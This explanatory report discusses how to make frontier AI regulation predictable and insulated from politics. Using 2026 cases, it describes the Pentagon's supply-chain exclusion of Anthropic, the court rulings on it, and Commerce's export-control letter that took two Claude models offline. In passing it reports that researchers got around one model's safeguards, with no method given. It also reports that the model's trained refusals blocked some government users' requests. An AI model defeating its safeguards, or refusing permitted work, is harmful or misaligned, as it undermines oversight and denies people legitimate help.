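# Designing Predictable Regulation of Frontier AI Developers, Insulated from Political Pressure

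## What predictability and political insulation mean in regulation

Frontier AI regulation is the body of laws, orders and informal arrangements through which governments control the companies that build the most capable AI models. Much of the debate about it concerns the content of the rules, such as which models to cover and what tests to require. Predictability and political insulation concern how officials use the powers they have. Predictability is the degree to which a company can tell in advance what a rule requires, how officials will apply it and how long it will last. Political insulation is the set of legal and practical arrangements that keep elected officials from steering a regulator's decision about a particular company. The two usually go together, since a decision that depends on one politician's goodwill is hard to foresee. But a regulator that politicians cannot influence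 may be just as hard to predict if it works without a written standard.

Predictability and political insulation became pressing in the United States in 2026. *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) cites the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a Commerce Department order that took two of the company's models offline, and a Supreme Court ruling that lets the president dismiss a federal trade commissioner despite a statute limiting such removals. Wilf-Townsend, a law professor, grants that the government had clear reasons to worry about the wide release of tools that help cyberattackers, but objects that officials acted alone, without published standards, and apparently against one company when its competitors may have been in the same position.

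### Frontier developers and the government's levers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, so which companies qualify changes as the technology advances. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear American leaders. It lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as other developers of frontier models.

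A statute needs a threshold that a lawyer can check. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models as highly capable general models that could pose severe risks to public safety. They acknowledged that this definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use, and suggested the amount of computing used in training as a first approximation. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, takes this approach. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, including later fine-tuning, and classifies their developers as "large" if their annual gross revenues exceed $500 million.

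Governments have six main powers over frontier AI developers, and legislators created most of them for other purposes. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memo from the Institute for Law & AI, reviews the American ones.

Through procurement, the government can choose what to buy, what terms to set, and which suppliers to exclude. Under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, the president can also make companies put certain defence contracts ahead of their other work. Export control lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a controlled item goes abroad, and the regulations define "export" so broadly that showing the item to a foreign national inside the United States can count. The department can impose this requirement on a whole category of goods by writing a rule, or on a single company by sending an is-informed letter, which tells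 the company that a named export now needs a licence.

Under ordinary licensing, a company needs permission before it releases a model, or even before it trains one. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes a lighter system in which developers would register their most advanced models and disclose what they know about them, but would not have to pass any test. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model is registered. An unregistered model would have no lawful commercial buyers, so suspending a model's registration would take it off the commercial market.

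Investigative powers let the government demand information. The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act this way to require safety-test results from developers. Liability makes a company pay for harm after it occurs. Subsidies influence companies by offering grants, loans and purchase commitments, which can carry conditions. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that all these existing powers together could not provide complete oversight without new legislation.

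The levers differ in how much discretion they give officials, meaning the freedom to choose among outcomes that the written rule leaves open. A court decides a liability suit after the harm, under law that binds every defendant, while an official sends an is-informed letter to a single recipient before any harm occurs.

### Clear rules, lasting rules, equal rules

A company that calls regulation unpredictable may mean that it cannot understand the rule, that it expects the rule to change, or that it suspects officials of going easier on a competitor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) sets out the best-known list of formal requirements for law, which the legal philosopher Lon Fuller drew up in the 1960s. Under Fuller's list, laws should be general, public, prospective, coherent, clear, stable and practicable, and officials should act in line with them. Clarity,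 stability and generality are separate requirements, so a rule can meet any one of them and fail the others.

Clarity depends largely on drafting. A driver knows better what is required under a numerical speed limit than under a duty to drive at a "reasonable" speed, and SB 53's computing threshold is also numerical. Lawyers call vaguer norms standards. Standards suit situations that vary too much for a number, but those who must comply have to guess how an official or a court will later judge their conduct.

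A clear rule may still be short-lived. President Biden's executive order on AI placed requirements on the makers of powerful models, but the next administration rescinded it, which made developers' knowledge of its exact wording useless.

Equal treatment is separate from clarity and stability. An is-informed letter can be perfectly clear and stay in force for years, yet it binds only one company. That alone does not make it improper, because every legal system needs particular orders. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Joseph Raz held that open and fairly stable general rules should guide the making of such orders. The test for a one-company order is therefore whether it rests on a general rule that would also have applied to a competitor in the same position. Even a rule that is clear, lasting and equally applied can do harm.

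### The commitment problem

Stability is the hardest of these to provide, because whoever makes a rule can usually repeal it. The classic work on this problem is about telephone and electricity regulation.

Spiller's 1992 working paper, *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization*, considers an electricity distributor and the city it serves. Before the company builds, the city wants the investment and has every reason to promise decent prices. Once the network is built, it has little value in any other use. The city can then hold prices below what it would cost to replace the network, and the company will keep operating because a poor return is better than none. The city is always tempted to do this because cheap electricity wins votes. Spiller calls this administrative expropriation. The government takes the value of an investment through ordinary price and licence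 decisions, without seizing anything. A company that expects this builds less than it should, or nothing. In Jamaica, after independence in 1962, the government announced that it would renegotiate the telephone company's licence and grant no more price increases, and the parent company stopped all investment.

Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, compared telecommunications regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They found that many different regulatory procedures could work as long as something restrained arbitrary administrative action, and that long-term investment did not take place without such restraint. *The Institutions of Regulation* concludes from this that the details of price and entry rules matter only once officials are constrained.

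The theory needs some adjustment to fit AI. Spiller thought most industries could do without special safeguards because their assets have other uses or because they sell abroad. That largely describes a frontier developer's chips and models, but not its compliance work. A reporting system built to one statute's specification is worth little once the statute is gone, so the money spent on it is sunk, like money spent on a telephone line. A government that can change its mind cannot credibly promise to keep the rule, so companies underinvest in complying with it.

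A hypothetical example shows how sensitive the decision is to the rule's chance of surviving. Suppose compliance costs 100 now and saves the company 30 a year for five years, through quicker approvals and fewer penalties, but only while the rule survives. If the rule is certain to last, the company saves 150. Let p be the chance that the rule survives any given year. The rule must survive one year for the first saving, two years for the second, and so on, so the expected saving is 30 × (p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵).

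| Year | Expected saving if p = 90% | Expected saving if p = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.0 | 24.0 |
| 2 | 24.3 | 19.2 |
| 3 | 21.9 | 15.4 |
| 4 | 19.7 | 12.3 |
| 5 | 17.7 | 9.8 |
| Total | about 111 | about 81 |

Early compliance work pays if the rule has a 90% chance of surviving, but not if the chance is 80%. Break-even is near 87%, so a little doubt about the rule is enough to make the work a loss. A company that discounts future money at 5% a year would value the expected return at only about 97 even at 90%, so it would keep its 100. The calculation is incomplete, because a rule may tighten instead of disappearing, which could make early compliance work more valuable.

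### Tools of insulation

Governments have found ways to make their promises more believable, mostly by tying the hands of their own successors. Jamison (2026), in *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation*, describes regulatory independence as a bundle of such features, of which no agency has the full set. The main tools are these:

- Removal protection means that the head of an agency can lose the job only for causes stated in law, such as neglect of duty.
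- Fixed and staggered terms give each official a set number of years with different end dates, so that a new government cannot replace everyone at once.
- An agency with its own funding, usually fees from the industry, does not have to ask politicians for money.
- Written criteria set down, before any case arises, what a company has to show.
- Deadlines keep officials from blocking a product by never deciding.
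- Published reasons let outsiders compare a decision with the criteria and with earlier decisions.
- Court review allows judges to overturn a decision that breaks the law.
- Separating the evaluator from the decision-maker puts the technical finding and the choice of what to do about it in different hands, which makes it harder to bend the finding quietly.

Removal protection, terms of office and funding protect the regulator. The other tools limit what the regulator can decide, so they still have some effect even where a president can dismiss the regulator. It follows, as Jamison advises, that Congress should make up for weakening removal protection by writing more specific mandates and stricter procedures.

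Shielding regulators from political pressure without constraining their decisions is risky. Spiller warned that an independent agency with a vague mandate may offer investors little safety, since such an agency can bankrupt a company even against the government's wishes. Chile wrote an explicit electricity law that narrowed regulators' discretion before it sold its power companies, and private generators went on to invest heavily. Argentina sold its telephone network while keeping wide discretion for the government, and only three outside investors wanted to take over the companies. These outcomes fit the theory that limiting discretion encourages investment, but the two countries and industries differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove much.

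The design of a regulatory tool can matter more than its presence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, must evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This protects companies from delay and from a politicised veto, but the institute observes that the requirement is binding only to the extent that CAISI has enough staff to keep up. If a missed deadline led to automatic refusal instead, the developer would bear the consequences of CAISI's delay.

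### Independence in law and in practice

Officials may lack in practice the independence that a statute grants them. Hanretty and Koop (2012) studied this gap in *Shall the law set them free?*. They define independence in practice as taking day-to-day decisions free of politicians' threats, inducements and preferences. Because this is harder to observe than independence in law, which can be read in the statute, they used two proxies from research on central banks: how often an agency changes its chief executive within six months of a change of government, and how fast its chief executives turn over. Their data covered 321 chief executives at 87 agencies in Western Europe. They found that legal independence was an important determinant of practical independence, but that the strength of the country's rule of law and the number of veto players (actors whose agreement a government needs before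 it can act) also mattered.

An obvious weakness of the measure, which they discuss, is that a chief executive may stay in office a long time by being obedient. However, only 26 chief executives in their data served twelve years or more, and 18 of those ran agencies where no chief executive had been replaced soon after a change of government.

In these examples, politicians usually got around legal protection by waiting for a regulator's term to end and declining to renew it. The head of Portugal's competition authority lost the post this way after disputes with ministers over antitrust measures against former state-owned utilities. Outright dismissal was rare, though a new Greek government replaced the entire board of the financial markets regulator after the 2004 election. Protection against removal does not stop ministers from refusing to renew a term, so a single long, non-renewable term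 would be a better defence.

Ministers can also put pressure on regulators through their budgets. Risk & Regulation's *Are regulators the new men in black*, an article on an OECD survey of 48 regulators, reports that 88% of those that get their budgets from the executive get them annually, which gives ministers a yearly chance to show displeasure. Officials can also bypass the regulator by jawboning, which means using threats or informal pressure instead of a legal order to get a company to act. The Center for American Progress argues that the White House's "voluntary" arrangement for frontier models is in effect a licence, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. But regulators can also be more independent in practice than the law suggests. Hanretty and Koop note that statutes in Commonwealth countries often give ministers sweeping powers over agencies that nobody expects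 them to use regularly.

### What insulation and fixed rules cost

Insulation takes power from people whom voters can dismiss. Even Wilf-Townsend, who wants more of it for AI, concedes that electoral accountability requires elected officials to have some oversight of agencies, and considers absolute independence neither attainable nor desirable. An agency insulated from politicians can also still suffer regulatory capture, in which it comes to serve the companies it regulates instead of the public. Industry support may even make it easier for a regulator to defy a minister. An article in War on the Rocks argues that doing without an agency would not solve this problem, because companies' unchecked claims would then settle public questions. That is a good argument for having a competent agency, but it does less to show how far elected officials should stay out of its decisions.

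Fixed rules can become outdated. Levy and Spiller found that commitment may require inflexible regulation, and an earlier working paper by Spiller noted that a tightly bound regulator cannot adjust to new products and technologies. This is a serious problem in AI, where, as Winter and Bullock point out in *Radical Optionality*, capabilities advance in months. They want definitions that regulators can update faster than a legislature amends a statute. In California, however, amendments to SB 53 removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer and substituted an annual report with recommendations to the Legislature, according to a California State Assembly analysis. This protects developers from having the definition changed by a single official, but the public may end up with a definition that covers the wrong developers because, as Anderljung and colleagues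 had warned, better data and algorithms can produce leading models without more computing power.

The same paper contains what is probably the best case for discretion. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, so nobody can write a complete list of criteria beforehand, and an official who discovers a serious danger cannot wait for a new statute. One partial answer is to write the emergency procedure in advance. *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026) proposes a predefined response for each level of severity. The known risk of such schemes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that officials start using the looser emergency rules in ordinary times.

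As another compromise, Jamison suggests rules that nobody can change before they expire on a set date. In the earlier example, a rule guaranteed for four years that then lapses would return 120 on the outlay of 100, more than an open-ended rule with a 90% chance of surviving each year. When the rule expired, legislators could rewrite it to suit the technology of the time. This approach would work only if companies believed the guarantee.

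### Questions to put to any regulator

Bailey wants clear lines of authority over frontier models. The following questions, proposed as tests of that authority, apply equally well to older regulators, such as central banks and aircraft certifiers. Who decides, and who can dismiss that person? What standard applies, and was it written down before the case arose? How much notice did the company get, and could it answer the evidence before the decision took effect? What reasons did the decision-maker give, and can outsiders check them? Who can review the decision, and can they do it soon enough to matter?

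## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

A supply-chain risk designation is a US government finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, which bars it from covered contracts. In March 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of Defense (now styled the Department of War), designated Anthropic under two statutes after the company refused a contract term. A federal judge in California struck down one designation in August, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September. Hegseth also used procurement to stop other companies from using Anthropic's products, which is harsher than a buyer's usual response to terms it dislikes, buying elsewhere.

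### From contract talks to exclusion

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Throughout this period, Anthropic's usage policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The policy was purely contractual, as Anthropic could not directly see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits. Much of this account rests on sworn statements from Anthropic's own staff, which the government did not dispute in court.

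In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The demand therefore rested on a written rule that also applied to Anthropic's competitors, but no such rule supported the penalty for refusing. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record until the dispute had reached the press.

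Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. He threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused, or said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused in a public statement on the 26th.

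At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, and that the decision was final.

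The formal documents came afterwards. On 2 March, the next working day, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page risk memo. Hegseth signed the determinations on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. On 5 March, the department's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

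### Two statutes and two courts

Congress passed the first statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010, out of concern that a globalised technology industry had left military networks open to attack. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The table draws on Lin's order for the first statute and on the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) for the second.

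| | § 3252 | § 4713 (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a covered technology product |
| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
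| Warning to the supplier | The statute requires none | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless the agency head finds an urgent national security interest |
| Other checks | Consultation with procurement officials, a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, and a notice to Congress discussing less intrusive measures | A written determination that specifies the class of procurement actions |
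| Reach | Contracts and subcontracts for national security systems | Agency contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it for agency work |
| Court | Federal district court | The D.C. Circuit only, on a petition filed within 60 days |

The last row explains why Anthropic filed cases in two courts on 9 March. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) points out that the D.C. Circuit alone can review that kind of designation but, as an appeals court, generally cannot be the first court to hear other federal claims.

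### The California rulings

Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. It suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation, and she wrote in it that the idea of branding an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with the government was "Orwellian" (Washington Examiner, *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*, 2026). Her final ruling came on 27 August.

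Lin held that § 3252 covers covert acts and hacks, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. The government argued that Anthropic's hostility in the press suggested it might turn to sabotage, but Lin found no articulable reason to expect that. She reasoned that the statute would hardly limit the Secretary if stubbornness and awkward questions were enough to make a vendor an adversary.

The Pentagon had also failed to follow the required procedure. Hegseth asserted that no less intrusive measure was available, but the record contained no discussion of such measures, and his six identical letters to congressional committees omitted the discussion that the statute requires. The regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but it was written instead by Michael, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Lin concluded that the stated reasons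 were probably a pretext.

She also found two constitutional violations. A retaliation claim under the First Amendment requires a company to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. Lin relied on a post in which Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and a memo in which Michael listed the company's increasingly hostile conduct in the press among the reasons its risk level had risen.

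The due process violation was that the government gave Anthropic no warning. The company learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. The government may act first and hear objections later in a real emergency, but Lin saw no emergency. She thought a hearing would have mattered, because Michael's memo rested on a technical mistake. He had written that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, but the company cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it.

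Lin accepted some claims but rejected the argument that Trump's order breached the separation of powers. She also repeated that the Pentagon could choose whichever AI vendor it liked.

### How the D.C. Circuit read "manipulate"

The appeals court was less receptive from the start, refusing on 8 April to suspend the § 4713 exclusion while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a contained financial risk to one company against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. They did agree to hear the case quickly.

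On 25 September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, rejected all of Anthropic's challenges. The majority read "manipulate" in the statute to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, because training determines how Claude operates, and a refusal denies the government a function. This reasoning does not depend on Anthropic's motive. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" and still described the manipulation as a certainty rather than a mere risk.

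Katsas also cited occasions when Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had examined one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and gave it little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

In considering less intrusive measures, the majority allowed the Secretary to exclude Anthropic outright rather than slowly review each system that used Claude, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority also accepted that the government had a legitimate need to act quickly, so a hearing after the exclusion was enough. That hearing was a request for reconsideration. Anthropic received the department's answer in early June, three months after the exclusion took effect.

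The ruling is least convincing where it defers on urgency. Hegseth had found that an urgent national security interest required immediate action, yet his department gave itself 180 days to remove the software. Anthropic argued in its emergency motion that the two were contradictory. A long phase-out does not disprove urgency, because removing software from working military systems takes time, and there may be good reason to stop new installations at once. But officials could have spent a week of those 180 days hearing the company explain how its models work.

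Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had said that she saw no evidence of "maliciousness" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*) and had called the Pentagon's conduct "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). Her dissent relied on the standard rule that a general phrase at the end of a list in a statute takes its meaning from the items before it. Because "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", she would have limited it to subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction in good faith.

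### Where the courts disagreed

The two statutory rulings are compatible. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because "adversary" in § 3252 implies a hostile motive and "any person" in FASCSA does not.

The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile, since both courts applied the same amendments to largely the same events. The Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic after its public criticism. The D.C. Circuit took this as evidence that the dispute was about a contract term, and noted that the department had never punished the company during years of advocacy. Lin thought the negotiations showed that officials were punishing the company in public while dealing with it normally in private. The courts also disagreed about whether a hearing could have mattered.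 Lin would not assume that Hegseth would have ignored better information, while the D.C. Circuit majority treated the procedural lapses as harmless because, in its view, an earlier hearing would not have affected the decision.

The two courts disagreed partly because they were judging different actions. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from Pentagon work. Lin reviewed the ban across all agencies and the order to contractors to cut every commercial tie, and the government conceded that no statute authorised that order. The narrower exclusion is easier to explain as a contract dispute, and Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February supports the majority here because it tied the designation to the contract term, not to anything Anthropic had said. But wanting a dependable military supplier cannot explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, so Lin's finding of retaliation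 is more persuasive on the wider measures.

### The military's case and the reply

The government argues that a military that builds a model into its planning must know in advance that the model will do what commanders ask. The supplier decides in training what the model will refuse, and outsiders cannot easily inspect the result. In his memo, Michael described Claude as a "black box" under a hostile party's control. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that officials call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. An Anthropic executive later questioned the use of Claude in an overseas operation, which press reports identified as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, but the majority accepted that the episode left officials unsure whether Claude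 would perform when needed.

Another argument concerns democratic accountability. Elected officials answer for military decisions, but a company that sets limits on lawful operations shares in those decisions without answering to voters. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a mission-critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. The government says that ending Anthropic's own contracts would not have been enough, because Claude also reaches the Pentagon inside other companies' products.

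Anthropic's defenders do not dispute that the Pentagon may stop buying Claude, but they object that officials used a law against compromised technology to punish a supplier for refusing the Pentagon's terms. The technical case for calling Claude dangerous narrowed in court. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation, but by 24 March he was discussing only the risk in future updates. The Pentagon tests each new model and decides whether to install it. Lin noted that the government had conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other opaque AI model. She also observed that Michael's memo did not mention the problem of subcontractors, and that ordinary procurement rules appear able to handle it.

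The dependence argument is a good reason to change suppliers, and probably to make prime contractors change too, but it does not distinguish Anthropic from a company that accepts every term today and trains its next model differently. The majority's reading of the statute doesn't distinguish them either. As the National Law Review points out, a software company that can cut off a customer for non-payment can "deny" a function, and one that can send updates can "manipulate" a product. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) objects that the court relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

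### Contractors and further review

Before any court had ruled, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic predicted that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they stood.

That forecast is hard to test. The D.C. Circuit noted that the company's reported valuation had passed $900 billion since the exclusion. Lin gave little weight to similar evidence because her injunction had restored the status quo. But the injunction didn't cover the § 4713 exclusion, which stayed in force throughout. The company's growth suggests that it could bear losing Pentagon work alone, and that the wider bans Lin had blocked were the greater danger.

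Contractors must now work out what the surviving exclusion covers. The standard clause forbids them to use a banned product "as part of the performance of the contract". The National Law Review asks whether this includes a personnel or accounting tool that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports the work. Contractors have also received differently worded requests to certify that they do not use Anthropic's products, and some may stop using them entirely as a precaution. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, complains of this uncertainty in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

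On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every government contractor. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question. Two days later, with the request still pending, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. In California, Lin's permanent injunction remains in place. Neither case concerns the export-control letter that took two of Anthropic's models offline in June.

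### The definition and the calendar

According to the majority, the outcome under the statutes depended on a few words. If FASCSA had referred to an "adversary", the Pentagon would have needed evidence of hostile intent, which it did not have. Few people would have noticed the difference between "subvert" and "manipulate" when Congress was drafting a law about compromised technology, but eight years later that difference determined whether the government could exclude a leading AI developer for training its product to refuse some requests. A drafter who wants predictable decisions should therefore state whether motive matters and whether a limit that a supplier openly discloses in its contract can count as a risk.

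FASCSA entitles a supplier to notice and a chance to respond, but this offers little protection if an official can waive both by declaring urgency and a court then calls the omission harmless. A statute could require the official to give specific reasons for the urgency, and could end the exclusion automatically if no hearing is held within a few weeks.

Lin blocked the widest measures 27 days after the social-media posts, and the litigation made Michael's memo public and led the government to drop its claim about mid-operation shutdowns. Review of the § 4713 exclusion was much slower. Even on an expedited schedule, the D.C. Circuit ruled on 25 September, 200 days after Anthropic filed and more than three weeks after the 180-day removal period had ended. The Pentagon had meanwhile kept winding down its use of Claude and aimed to finish by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US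 judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. A ruling for Anthropic would therefore have come when the removal was nearly complete. Congress could avoid this by giving the court a deadline shorter than the removal period, which would still let the military stop new purchases at once.

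## The export-control letter that took two AI models offline

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic limited the use of Claude in military work. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict whom the company could serve, and Anthropic switched off its two newest models worldwide. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review of such models.

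### The voluntary review of 2 June

Trump had planned to sign the order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The administration had reportedly considered mandatory reviews before dropping the idea, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The rejected draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its release to other partners, while some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order allows the government up to 30 days with the model.

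The final text appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Developers can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help officials choose those partners. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency share responsibility for the scheme and had 60 days to design it. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, using a classified test of the models' hacking abilities. The Commerce Department is only consulted.

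The order sets no capability threshold, because the classified test will determine it, and officials share the test results with developers only "as appropriate". It also does not explain how serious a weakness in a model's safeguards must be before the developer should hold the model back, or what officials may do if the developer disagrees.

Under one clause of the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing them. This clause limits only that section, though a developer might have read it as a broader promise. Other clauses preserve departments' existing legal powers and rule out any right that a company could enforce in court. The order therefore left Commerce's export powers unchanged.

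### Eighteen days of controls

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was released to the general public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. A person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

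On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told senior officials that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. The next day Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter required a licence before either model went to any foreign destination or "foreign person", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

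On 26 June Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 from the controls for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

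Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked the lifting of the restrictions to commitments from Anthropic, according to the German broadcaster DW. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company promised earlier government access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for government testing. These commitments go beyond the requests in the voluntary order.

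### One letter, two legal grounds

Lutnick's order was an is-informed letter, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send privately to a single company. The licence requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers, often before issuing public rules. The June letter instead covered every foreigner in the world.

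One of the two legal grounds Lutnick cited was Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Four members of Congress, two from each party, questioned whether it had used the power properly. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asked whether officials had followed the section's interagency and public-notice process, and if not, why they thought they could skip it.

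The other ground was section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which allows BIS to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this fear a factual basis, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on that ground unprecedented. The government could answer that intelligence services work through third countries, so a ban limited to China and Russia would be easy to evade. That argument supports wide controls, but it hardly justifies including every allied government.

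Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS, defended the procedure at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler said an is-informed letter does not need their approval. Commerce can therefore impose a licence requirement with less internal review than a licence application gets.

### Whether using a model is an export

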